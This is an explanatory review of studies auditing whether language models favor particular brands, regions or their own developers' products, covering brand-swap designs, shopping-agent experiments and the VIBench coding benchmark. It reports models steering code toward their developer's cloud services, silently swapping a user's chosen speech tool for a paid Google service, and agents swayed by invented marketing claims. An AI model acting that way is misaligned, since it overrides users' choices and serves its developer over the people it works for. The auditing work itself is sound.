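*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) tests for geographic favoritism against a baseline of equal exposure. Its framework, ChoiceEval, divides users into nine groups, such as budget-conscious buyers and people who care most about convenience. GPT-4o wrote 23 questions for each group on each of ten topics, for a total of 2,070. In March 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 these questions in English from Sweden and extracted up to five recommendations from each answer. Newer models have since replaced all three.

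All three models had strong favorites. Tesla was among the top five recommendations in 89% to 92% of answers about electric cars, depending on the model, and Samsung in at least 91% of those about smartphones. Averaged over the ten topics, each model included its favorite in 70% to 76% of answers. Marriott and Stanford were also favorites of all three models in their categories, even though DeepSeek comes from a Chinese developer. Because the models shared these favorites, an auditor who used the other assistants as the baseline would have missed much of the favoritism.

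To compare regions, Rienecker and colleagues calculated

log[(US recommendations + 0.5) / (European recommendations + 0.5)]

for each user group and averaged the results. The 0.5 prevents division by zero. They tested whether the average differed from zero, which would mean equal representation, and made the same comparison between the US and Asia. GPT-4o's average for hotel chains was 1.17, so it recommended American chains about 3.2 times as often as European ones (e^1.17).

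For laptops, GPT-4o's average was 4.96, or about 143 American recommendations for every European one. The baseline is flawed here because Europe has few sizable laptop makers, so even excellent advice would fail the test.

Rienecker and colleagues also compared some results with outside data. By their count, the top ten in the QS World University Rankings 2025 included five European universities, four American and one Asian. GPT-4o recommended American universities about 8.6 times as often as European ones. This baseline alone can't easily explain a gap that large, though some other rankings put more American universities at the top.

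Their check on running shoes is weaker. They note that the ten companies with the highest sales include four American, three European and three Asian firms, whereas the models mostly recommended American brands. But their source ranks footwear companies by total revenue, which includes sales of other kinds of shoe. Counting companies also gives Nike the same weight as much smaller firms.

The results for weekend trips are more puzzling. Nine of GPT-4o's ten most recommended cities were in the US, as were all ten of Gemini's. Rienecker and colleagues contrast this with the ten cities that international travelers visit most, eight in Asia and two in Europe. That is a poor baseline, because most people don't cross an ocean for a weekend. A better explanation is that GPT-4o and Gemini responded as if the user were American. Gemini most often suggested Asheville, North Carolina, which is too far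 for a weekend trip from Sweden. DeepSeek recommended European cities about 2.7 times as often as American ones.

The audit is good evidence that these older models leaned toward American options when answering in English, but much weaker evidence that they favored any particular company. BYD sold more electric cars than Tesla worldwide but did not sell passenger cars in the US when the study ran, so Tesla's lead in the answers could be sensible advice for an American but poor advice for a Swede.

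### Drug choices and real prescribing

Outside baselines work best when the competing products are nearly identical, as brand-name drugs and their generic versions usually are. In October 2026, Sato, Ueda and colleagues published a study in *Nature Health* of how language models choose among products with the same active ingredient. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes the design. The researchers wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios covering 123 combinations of disease and drug. They specified the active ingredient in each scenario and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to recommend a product.

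This produced about 880,000 answers, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a press release from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which funded the work. Each ingredient had an average of 5.5 approved products, so an even split would have given each product about 18% of first choices. Instead, one product per ingredient received an average of 97.5%. The favored products were mostly brand-name drugs, and they tended to rank high in Google results and have their own Wikipedia pages.

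These choices did not match what doctors prescribe. Pace (2026) reports in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi* that the models tended to overlook the most frequently prescribed products and recently approved ones. Some products they named were no longer on sale. Wanjek reports that in a simulation that replaced the real mix of products with the models' choices, the annual cost of the drugs rose by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. Asking the models to prefer cheap or generic products helped somewhat, but their answers still concentrated on a few products.

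This is stronger evidence of favoritism than a gap in market share usually provides. The products share an ingredient, which rules out most differences in quality and purpose that could justify such a strong preference, and the preferred products often cost more. Five models from several developers showed the same preference, so agreement among models is not evidence of neutrality. The link with Google rankings and Wikipedia is only a correlation. Wanjek's title hints that drug makers' marketing caused the preference, but the correlation does not establish that, much less that anyone paid for it.

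Real prescribing also has two possible baselines, because a doctor can write a brand name and a pharmacist can then supply the generic. *The Case for Reforming Drug Naming* cites an analysis of visits to US doctors in 2003, which found that doctors prescribed multisource drugs (those sold by more than one manufacturer) by brand name a median of 79% of the time. Patients receive the brand much less often. *Factors Associated With Prescriptions for Branded Medications* examined 169 million claims for such drugs in 2017 under Medicare Part D, the US government's prescription drug program, and found that 4.9% were for the branded product.

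The two figures come from different years and groups of patients, but they suggest that a model that answers with a brand name may be close to what many doctors write on prescriptions but far from what patients receive. The $55.6 million cost estimate assumes that patients get the product the model names, so it probably overstates the extra cost wherever pharmacists substitute generics.

There can also be sound medical reasons to prefer a brand. In the Medicare data, the ten drugs for which prescribers most often insisted on the brand were all epilepsy drugs. Doctors generally avoid switching patients between versions of those drugs, because even a small difference in absorption could cause toxicity or bring back seizures.

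### Insurers and market share

The vendor Brainpan.AI compared insurers' prominence in AI answers with their market shares. In the second quarter of 2026, it gave 300 insurance-shopping prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Copilot and collected 1,500 answers, which contained 4,328 unpaid mentions of 134 brands. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Search Changes Insurance Marketing* presents the results. Amica had 7.6% of the measured visibility in home insurance but about 0.7% of the market, a ratio of 10.8. Farmers had about 3.6% of the auto insurance market but 0.05% of the visibility.

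Both ratios need caution. The benchmark's overall score combines five measures: share of mentions (35%), strength of recommendation (25%), position (20%), citations (15%) and how often the brand is among the first three (5%). If "visibility" means that score, dividing it by market share compares different kinds of quantity. If it means share of mentions, Farmers' 0.05% would be only about two mentions even out of all 4,328, and its figure covers auto insurance alone. That is too few to calculate a precise ratio, although it would still mean that Farmers rarely appeared.

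The kind of mention also matters. Recamara (2026), in *AI chatbots don't recommend insurers in proportion to their market share*, reports that The Hartford was among the first three brands in 88.1% of the answers that mentioned it, but only 27.6% of its appearances included an active recommendation, the lowest rate among the ten highest-ranked brands.

Amica's results could also look different against a quality baseline. In one edition of its auto insurance satisfaction study, J.D. Power ranked Amica first in New England for the third year running. That ranking covers one region and a different type of policy, so it can't justify a ratio of 10.8 in home insurance. But an assistant that weighed customer satisfaction could well recommend a small, well-liked insurer far more often than its sales would suggest.

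Brainpan.AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion that insurers should measure their AI visibility. Its founder, Kevin Walsh, told Recamara that many companies do not yet measure this channel. But the benchmark comes with a warning that it does not rank insurers by quality or value.

### How a match can hide favoritism

A difference from a baseline does not establish favoritism, since the brand may have better products or the auditor may have chosen the wrong market segment. Matching the baseline does not rule out favoritism either. Suppose an insurer has 20% of the market, but its policies are the best choice for only 12% of the people asking. If a commission raises its share of recommendations from 12% to 20%, the ratio of its recommendation share to its market share is exactly 1. An average can also hide differences between types of question. An assistant might recommend the insurer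 in 30% of answers about expensive policies and 10% of answers about cheap ones, which averages 20% if the two kinds of question are equally common.

A market-share baseline can move toward the assistant's recommendations as buyers follow them. The software company in the earlier example has 20% of the market and 35% of first picks. If half of all buyers begin to follow the assistant while the rest buy as before, the company's share of new sales rises to 27.5%. The ratio of its share of first picks to its market share then falls from 1.75 to about 1.27, even though the assistant's behavior has not changed. Sales data from before people began to rely on assistants avoid this problem but become less useful as products change.

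## Changing one thing at a time with paired prompts and brand swaps

A paired-prompt audit can show whether an assistant prefers a brand because of its name, which market shares and search volumes can't. The auditor sends two prompts that differ in only one respect and compares the answers with each other, so no outside baseline is needed. If one prompt calls a shoe Brooks and the other calls the same shoe Asics, a consistent difference in how often the assistant recommends it must come from the name.

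Social scientists have long used this design to study discrimination in hiring. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes a classic version by Carlsson and Rooth, in which Swedish employers received identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. Legitimate reasons for rejecting an applicant apply equally to both versions of an application, so they can't explain a gap in the replies.

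This method is easier to repeat on language models than on employers, who would notice if they received the same application twice under different names. If a model has no memory of earlier conversations, an auditor can repeat the comparison hundreds of times without earlier trials affecting later ones.

### How to run a brand swap

1. Take one real product page and replace every name on it with a placeholder. That includes the product's name, its trademarked technologies, any product codes and the web address, as well as the brand.
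2. Fill in the placeholders with brand A's names for one prompt and brand B's for the other, and leave every other word alone.
3. Add a few competing products that never change. Rotate the order so that each product appears in each position equally often under both names.
4. Ask each prompt in a new conversation, and repeat the test with many different questions.
5. Compare answers only within pairs that share the same question, competitors and order.

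Models often favor whichever option comes first. When Laurito and colleagues offered models two product descriptions at a time, GPT-4 picked the first one 75% of the time and Llama 3 70B picked it 83% of the time. An auditor who always listed Brooks first would mostly measure this order bias.

Running every pair in both orders removes the advantage of being listed first, but it can still hide part of a preference. Suppose a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of brand, and picks Brooks in 90% of the remaining cases. Across both orders, Brooks wins 58% of the time (half of 80%, plus 90% of 20%), which looks like a mild preference. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position effects in shopping agents were concentrated at lower levels of reasoning effort, so auditors should use the same level as the product they are auditing.

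### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose an auditor runs 200 pairs and records whether the assistant chose the shoe under each name.

| | Chosen under name B | Not chosen under name B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen under name A | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Not chosen under name A | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The assistant chose the shoe 55% of the time under name A and 45% under name B, a gap of 10 percentage points. In 140 pairs, the outcome was the same under both names. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores those pairs and uses only the other 60. If the assistant had no preference between the names, the 60 pairs should split about 30 to 30. They actually split 40 to 20, which gives a test statistic of

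(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) ≈ 6.67

If the assistant had no preference, a value at least this large would occur about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.5 to 17.5 points, so the auditor can be fairly sure which name the assistant prefers but not how strong the preference is.

Treating the answers as two unrelated samples of 200 would give a p-value of about 0.045. Pairing gives a clearer result because it removes the variation between questions that suit this shoe under any name and questions that don't.

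Some of the 60 changes would have happened even if the name had stayed the same, because answers vary from run to run. Those accidental changes go in both directions equally often, so they add noise without favoring either brand. The auditor can measure how common they are by running some pairs with the same name in both prompts.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs came from 20 questions asked ten times each, the auditor should calculate a gap for each question and test those 20 numbers instead.

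### One real brand against nine invented ones

In their skincare test, Chu and Hou listed ten products together instead of putting two names on one product. One product was from a real brand, which was CeraVe, Paula's Choice or EltaMD depending on the type of product, and all ten had 4.5 stars and 5,000 reviews. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose one product, in English and in Chinese, and they picked the real brand all 670 times.

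Besides their names, the products differed slightly in their brief, neutral descriptions. That is unlikely to explain the result, since none of the 36 invented brands ever won in any of the four product types. Anker and Duracell were just as dominant when Chu and Hou repeated the test with USB cables and batteries.

The real brand's advantage shrank quickly when a competitor had a better rating or price. In two-product comparisons, an invented skincare brand won only 4% to 6% of the time when its attributes were identical to the real brand's. It won 64% of the time with a rating 0.1 stars higher, and 67% with the smallest price discount tested.

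Chu and Hou's estimate that 0.075 stars would offset the brand preference is an interpolation between two tested values, zero and 0.1. It is also an average over models that behaved very differently. At 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Claude's figure leveled off at about 42% as the rating advantage grew, so a better rating alone never fully offset its brand preference.

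Chu and Hou then kept the attributes identical and added marketing claims to the invented brand's description. Without any claim, the invented brand beat the real one about 4% of the time. The table shows how often it won with claims added.

| Claim added to the invented brand | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists and a clinical trial support it | 55% | 69% | 99% |
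| Many users praise it | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| It matches products at two to three times the price | 0% | 34% | 3% |
| Stock is limited | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Skin suffers without it | 0% | 25% | 2% |

On average, the fictitious clinical trial helped the invented brand as much as an extra 0.17 stars. When the description also claimed a Stanford partnership and an industry award, the brand's win rate fell to 9% with Claude but rose to 93% with GPT-4o-mini.

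The effect of a claim also depended on what the other sellers wrote. The real brand's win rate fell from 100% to about 20% when one of the nine invented brands cited a trial, but was 94% when all nine did. An auditor could therefore find that the same brand almost always wins or usually loses, depending on its competitors' descriptions.

### A smaller effect on full product pages

Monaco and colleagues ran a stricter brand swap using 24 of their Italian shopping questions. For each question, they collected five product pages from the brands' own websites and asked four models to rank them, with web search turned off. They used a trial run to pick the page that ranked closest to the middle, so that it had room to move up or down. They turned this page into a template and left the other four unchanged.

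The page appeared with five sets of names: its own brand and product, its own brand with an invented product, a better-known brand, a lesser-known brand and an invented brand. The last three also used the invented product name. The researchers combined each set with the original text and with each of three rewrites, and showed the pages twice in each of ten balanced orders. That makes 24 × 5 × 4 × 20 × 4 = 38,400 rankings.

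On average, the page ranked 3.21 under its true names and 3.65 under invented ones, a difference of 0.44 places. The 95% interval is wide for such a large experiment, from 0.23 to 0.69, because the rankings came from only 24 questions. Inventing just the product name lowered the page by 0.14 places, and inventing the brand name as well lowered it by another 0.30. The total drop ranged from 0.24 places for DeepSeek to 0.57 for GPT-5.5, and was larger for fashion and beauty (0.68) than for sport (0.26).

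Whether a brand was known at all seems to have affected the page's rank more than how well known it was. With the same invented product, the page ranked 0.19 places higher under the lesser-known brand than under the invented one, but only another 0.05 places higher under the better-known brand, which typically had a couple of hundred times as many Google searches.

The experiment doesn't rule out some benefit from fame, since the interval for that 0.05 runs from −0.11 to 0.22. On the 14 questions where the models rated the better-known brand as more familiar than the page's own brand, the gain was 0.15 places, which wasn't significant either. A null result is also compatible with the popularity bias in the researchers' audit of deployed assistants, because fame could help a brand get into an answer without helping it win once a model has its product page.

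Rewriting the page made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 wrote one version with a clearer structure, one with smoother prose and one in a more authoritative tone. The average gain was 0.02 places, and the interval excludes anything above 0.05. Monaco and colleagues did not allow the rewrites to add any facts, which would explain why they gained so little when Chu and Hou's invented clinical claims had a large effect.

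### Why the two experiments found such different effects

Chu and Hou measured how often a product won, while Monaco and colleagues measured how far it moved in the ranking. If ten products are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for the familiar name can decide every trial. The 0.44 places is an average. A page would average that loss if it dropped one place in 44 of every 100 rankings and stayed where it was in the rest.

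The competitors differed between the two tests, too. Monaco and colleagues' pages described five different products, so the models could rank one above another for many reasons other than the name. The four competing pages also kept their real brands. In the skincare test, the models compared one familiar name with nine unfamiliar ones and had almost no other information to use.

Another of Chu and Hou's experiments shows how much this matters. They had the models rank ten products while varying a product's brand, attributes and position in the list. With middling attributes, a real brand had an average rank of 1.50 and an invented one 5.62, a gap of about four places. With excellent attributes, both came first. With poor attributes, they averaged 9.61 and 9.98, a gap of less than half a place. The advantage of a familiar name thus varied with the product's attributes, even with the same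 models and type of product.

Over the whole experiment, attributes such as price and rating explained 82% of the variation in rank, and brand explained about 1%. Those shares depend on how widely the researchers varied the attributes, so they don't show that brand is unimportant in real shops.

The studies also used different models, languages and products, and no experiment has separated the effects of all these differences. The result from full product pages is probably closer to what most shoppers encounter, because real products seldom match on every attribute. The skincare result could be the better guide for nearly interchangeable products, such as batteries or generic drugs.

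### Randomizing price, position and ratings together

A brand swap measures the effect of a name but doesn't show how that effect compares with that of a lower price or a better rating. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop that allows such comparisons. In each trial, an AI shopping agent looked at a page of eight products, such as toothpastes or office lamps, and bought one. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products' positions, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick".

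Because all these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate a separate effect for each of them from the same trials, just under 4,000 per model. They used a conditional logit model, which gives every product a score:

score = position effect + label effects + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(reviews) + product effect

The agent picks a product with probability e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, b₂ was about 4.9, so an extra 0.1 stars added 0.49 to a product's score and multiplied its odds by e^0.49, or about 1.6. A 10% chance of being picked would rise to 15%. The same improvement would raise it to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

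Labels and position also had large effects. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9% if the position stayed the same. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a product's price could roughly double without reducing sales if the product moved from the second row to the first, whereas with Gemini the price could rise only 17%. Position still mattered when the agents read a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore it had little effect.

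Each product kept its own brand, so the product effect in the formula combines the brand with the photo, the title and everything else about the item that stayed fixed. An auditor could isolate the brand's effect by adding a brand swap to the design, and then express it as an equivalent price increase. For Claude, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score, and b₁ was −1.62, so the label offset a price e^(1.06/1.62) times as high, or about 92% more. If a brand name added 0.3 to the score, it would offset a price about 20% higher.

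The formula also helps explain why a name matters most between closely matched products. Adding 0.3 to a product's score raises a 50% chance by about 7 percentage points, but a 1% chance by only about a third of a point.

Allouah and colleagues also had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The rewrites raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent, although three-quarters of the individual changes were not significant. The gain is larger than expected from Monaco and colleagues' result, perhaps because the second AI could see which competitors were selling well and tailor the text to compete with them.

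The team later repeated the work with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a poster on that version, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that agents still bought fewer products labeled "Sponsored" and more products endorsed by the shop, and that the effect of position still differed between models. They also found that a model update can drastically change which products sell, so the percentages for the 2025 models are a poor guide to what current agents buy. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop and also found that agents' choices shifted substantially.

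### When the description gives the brand away

A model may recognize a product from a distinctive feature or a familiar phrase even after the auditor has replaced every name. Monaco and colleagues checked for this by showing the models each page without its real names and asking which brand it belonged to. The models were right 38% of the time. They identified two pages from the skincare brand The Ordinary every time, but never identified the brand of four other pages.

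If the model recognizes a page's real brand after a brand swap, the result could be distorted in either direction. The page might keep some of its real brand's advantage under the false name, which would make the name look less important than it is. Or the model might treat the false name as a sign of a counterfeit, which would make the name look more important than it is.

In this experiment, recognition had almost no correlation (0.10) with the overall effect of the true names. The 38% is also an upper limit, since the question invited the models to guess. But the benefit of a real product name came mostly from pages that the models recognized more than a quarter of the time, where it was 0.24 places, compared with 0.03 on the rest. Auditors would benefit from running a recognition test first and replacing pages that the models identify easily.

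### When the brand doesn't fit the product

Putting Nike's name on a page about an Asics shoe creates a product that doesn't exist. A model trained on information about both companies' products might rank the product lower for that reason, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model favors Asics.

Monaco and colleagues estimated the effect of this mismatch by comparing the page under its own brand with the page under the two other real brands, using the same invented product name each time. The mismatch lowered the page by 0.08 places, which was not statistically significant. For 15 of the questions, they also tried real products from the other brands, such as the Nike Pegasus. The page ranked about 0.1 places higher with these than with the invented product, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

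Those effects are small compared with the 0.44-place gap between true and invented names, but they could matter in a close comparison between two real companies. The auditor can cancel most of the effect by swapping in both directions, putting Nike's name on the Asics page and Asics's name on a Nike page, so that each brand appears once on its own page and once on the other's.

### When invented names look suspicious

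Invented brand names may sound fake. Chu and Hou's included SkinCrafters Pro and ExfoTech Systems. They had GPT-4o-mini generate candidates, then discarded any that had more than 100 Google results or that the models seemed to know. This screening makes it unlikely that a model had learned anything about the brands, but it doesn't make them sound like real companies.

Chu and Hou argue that the models were not simply penalizing unknown names. If they were, an invented brand would need a large advantage to win, but for cables and batteries, a rating about 0.09 stars higher was enough for it to win half the time. This is good evidence against a strong aversion to unknown names, but it doesn't rule out a mild one, which would be enough to make an invented brand lose every tie.

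Lesser-known real brands make a better comparison because their names are plausible, but the models may know something about them. Monaco and colleagues suggest using real companies founded after a model's training ended. Their names would be real but unfamiliar to the model, and an assistant with web search could find their websites.

Tests with invented names also can't show that a model favors one established company over another. An auditor who suspects that a model favors Nike needs to replace Nike with Adidas or Asics in the prompt.

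### When the prompt is unlike real use

Few shoppers give an assistant ten products with identical ratings and exactly 5,000 reviews each. Chu and Hou's skincare prompts also came from a single imaginary customer, a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. Monaco and colleagues used realistic pages, but they told the models that the pages were in random order and asked for a complete ranking, which few shoppers would do. Auditors can make the test more realistic by using real users' questions and letting the assistant answer in its normal format. They can then record which product it recommends first.

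A bigger difference is that the auditor has already chosen the products. A deployed assistant often has to find them first, and a familiar name may not help a product get found. Chu and Hou tested a simple version of this with a search program that passed along only the five descriptions that best matched the customer's request. When every brand used a neutral description, the real brand never made the top five, so the models never recommended it, but they recommended it every time when the program passed along all ten.

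Commercial search systems are more sophisticated and may well favor established brands. To find out, an auditor has to test the whole assistant with open questions, because a brand swap tests only how the model chooses between products it has already been shown.

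## Testing whether models favor their own developer's products

A brand swap might show that Google's Gemini favors Google's cloud storage over Amazon's, but not whether that is because Google made Gemini. To test for affiliation bias, an auditor gives the same tasks to the affiliated model and to several unaffiliated control models. A service's general popularity should affect all the models, so the auditor measures how much more often the affiliated model picks its developer's service than the controls do.

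Suppose a model picks its developer's services in 60% of its outputs, and three control models pick the same services in 30%, 40% and 50%. The controls average 40%, so the bias is 20 percentage points. If the controls also averaged 60%, the bias would be zero, even though the model usually picks its own developer's services.

Catal and colleagues built a benchmark called VIBench around this subtraction. For each scenario s, they calculate

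δ(s) = affiliated model's rate − average rate of the controls

where both rates are for services from the affiliated model's developer. The overall bias is

VIB = Σ w(s) × δ(s)

where w(s) is the share of the model's outputs that come from scenario s. Subtracting within each scenario matters because a company can have a popular speech service and an obscure database.

### Which cloud services models write into code

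VIBench has 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files or transcribing speech, for which several large companies sell comparable services. Each scenario contains four small Python tasks. The prompts describe the task in plain language, supply code with gaps to fill, or add a list of suitable services with details from their documentation.

Catal and colleagues tested two models each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, and counted Microsoft's services as affiliated with OpenAI. The controls were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast. Each of the 13 models answered every prompt five times, producing 15,600 pieces of code in total.

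A program identified the provider from library names, web addresses and similar clues. If a piece of code used two providers, each received half a point. Two researchers labeled 400 outputs by hand, and the program agreed with 398 of the final labels. They had used those labels to improve the program, so its accuracy on other outputs may be lower.

The table shows the bias in percentage points for this direct code generation and for agentic work, in which the model used tools to build a ten-file project.

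| Model | Direct generation | Agentic work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | −13.8 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | +2.6 | not tested |
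| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | +3.1 | not tested |

Six of the ten affiliated models had a significant positive bias in direct generation, but two had a significant negative one. The average bias across all ten was only 3 points. Amazon's two models had biases of similar size in opposite directions, so a uniform company policy is an unlikely explanation.

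Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias. It used Google's services in 47.0% of its code, compared with an average of 28.2% for the controls. Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM's services in 3.2% of its code, compared with about 0.2% for the controls, which is a small difference in percentage points but a large ratio.

All seven affiliated models that Catal and colleagues tested as agents had a positive bias, and the bias was larger than in direct generation for every model except Granite. Part of the increase could have come from the agents knowing about all ten files in advance, so the researchers had three models write the whole project in one answer, without tools. The share of Google's services in Gemini 2.5 Flash's code was 43%, compared with 79% when it worked as an agent on the same kind of prompt. Amazon's share in Nova Pro's code was 23%, compared with 70% as an agent. GPT-5.4 Mini changed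 little. Much of the increase for Gemini and Nova Pro therefore came from working as an agent.

### Whether an early choice carries over to later files

Four of the ten files in each project did jobs that didn't depend on which provider the first file used. For example, after writing code for a messaging service, the model had to translate a message or check it for unsafe content. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the provider choices in these later files. The figure was 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini with Microsoft's and OpenAI's services.

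A model that used Google for everything would score 100%, so those percentages don't show that the first choice influenced the later ones. Catal and colleagues therefore looked at scenarios in which the controls had also started with the affiliated provider. The controls stayed with Google 45% of the time, compared with 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the other four models they could compare this way also stayed with their own developer much more than the controls did, by 30 to 47 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

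The researchers then chose the first file's provider themselves and gave three models the finished file. Later files used the same provider 78% of the time when it was the model's own developer and 50% when it was a competitor. The provider in the first file therefore had some influence on later choices, but so did a preference for the developer's own services.

The models stayed with one provider less often when that provider was a competitor of their developer. Staying with one provider can be good engineering, since the customer has only one account and one bill to manage. That reason applies equally to a competitor's services, so it can't explain the difference.

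### How well the VIBench results hold up

Catal and colleagues recalculated the bias with every combination of the three controls. Every significant positive result stayed positive, but some changed a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias in direct generation ranged from 13.3 to 28.1 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the result ranged from −10.0 to +4.8, so its apparent bias against Google depends on the choice of controls.

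The study's confidence intervals account for differences between prompts but not for differences between models, which are large even among the 11 models with no known tie to Google. Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, used Google's services in 16% of its direct outputs, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite used them in 45%. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of all the models at 47%, only two percentage points above Nova 2 Lite.

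The agentic results are more convincing, although only four of the seven are strong evidence of a difference linked to the developer. The two Gemini models used Google's services in 71% and 49% of the relevant files, and none of the eight other models used them in more than 42%. Nova Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini also used their own developers' services far more than any unrelated model did. The evidence is weak for GPT-5.4, Granite and Qwen, which didn't clearly use their developers' services more than unrelated models did. Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, used Microsoft's and OpenAI's services slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did.

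Bias also varied with the wording of the prompt. In direct generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 30.9 points with plain descriptions, but −3.5 when the prompt listed alternatives. Nova Pro's bias rose from 4.9 to 16.8 points. Catal and colleagues report no significant difference between formats after correcting for multiple tests, but a 34-point change for one model is hard to dismiss. Listing alternatives made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias when it worked as an agent.

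The order in which services were listed had a large effect in agentic work. Four affiliated models used their own developers' services 67% of the time when those services came first and 30% when they came last. The main experiment rotated the order, so this effect didn't create the overall bias, but a product that always listed its own service first could easily increase it.

Most of the agentic results were similar when the researchers used different agent software, although Qwen's small bias disappeared.

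Catal and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as evidence of intent. They measured which services the code used, not why the model chose them or what the choice cost the developer.

### When a model replaces a service the user already has

VIBench tests models on writing new code, but a model asked to fix existing code could replace a service that the user chose deliberately. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened to one of its researchers, who asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech recognition service, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo just fixed the bug.

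Zhang and colleagues then tested seven models on 17,014 prompts. In 571,057 answers to prompts that contained code, they found 11,582 replacements, or about 2%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacements were most common when models debugged code or translated it from Python to Java, and rare (0.3%) when they added tests or features. Some replacements in translated code may have been necessary, because a Python library may have no Java version.

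Google supplied the new service in 14.9% of the replacements, more than any other provider. Microsoft had the largest share of the services that were replaced, at 11.5%. But a replacement alone is not evidence of affiliation bias, since Claude had the highest replacement rate and its developer doesn't run a general cloud business.

Even a 2% rate could matter if users don't notice. In a user test by Zhang and colleagues, 87% of participants missed the change and accepted the code. Telling the models to keep the named service made replacements much less common. GPT-4o's rate fell from 26.9% to 7.5% on a set of prompts that included many known to cause replacements. Asking for a fair and objective answer raised its rate to 35.8% and also made replacements more common with the other six models.

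Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to write new code. In 15 scenarios where Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered a service, most models used Amazon's most often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama used Google's. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, had 23% of the market but appeared in only 2% of the code for cloud hosting. Amazon had 32% of the market and appeared in just over 30%.

Researchers used the Gini index to measure how unevenly a model spread its choices among providers. The index is 0 when every provider gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one provider gets nearly everything. The median across models and scenarios was 0.80. But a high score doesn't imply affiliation bias. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google in 98.6% of its speech recognition code, despite having no known tie to Google. In VIBench, the correlation between a model's Gini index and its affiliation bias in direct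 generation was close to zero (−0.015).

VIBench's controls almost never used IBM or Alibaba in direct generation, which confirms that models concentrate on a few large providers. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored Google only as an agent, so the suggestion that Google's models favor Google applies more narrowly. It is less clear from the newer data whether models neglect Microsoft. The controls used Microsoft's or OpenAI's services in 27% of direct outputs, but that figure combines Azure with OpenAI's own services. VIBench did not test replacements in existing code, so the 2% rate describes only the older models.

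### Testing the product as well as the model

VIBench sends prompts directly to models through an API, a connection for programs. Developers often use a finished product instead, which adds its own instructions and tools. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* shows how much this can matter. It tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by asking them to add AI features to programs, without saying whose AI model to use. Codex almost always used OpenAI's, and Claude Code used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time. When the same Claude model was given the same tasks through the API, it used Anthropic's only 22% of the time.

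When the prompt described OpenAI's software as better documented and faster, Claude Code still used Anthropic's software 88% of the time, compared with 16% for the same model through the API. In the reverse test, Codex usually switched to Anthropic's software when told it was better. When asked to appoint an AI model as a judge, Claude Code chose Claude 92% of the time even though the prompt recommended a competitor, compared with 7% for the same model without Claude Code.

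Free Systems traces the difference in the coding tasks to a set of instructions about Anthropic's API that comes with Claude Code. The instructions include a description of when to use them. That description doesn't direct the model to prefer Anthropic, but the model's written reasoning cited it as a reason to choose Anthropic. The study found no meaningful bias when the two products graded code labeled as their own or a competitor's, so favoritism in one task doesn't imply favoritism in another.

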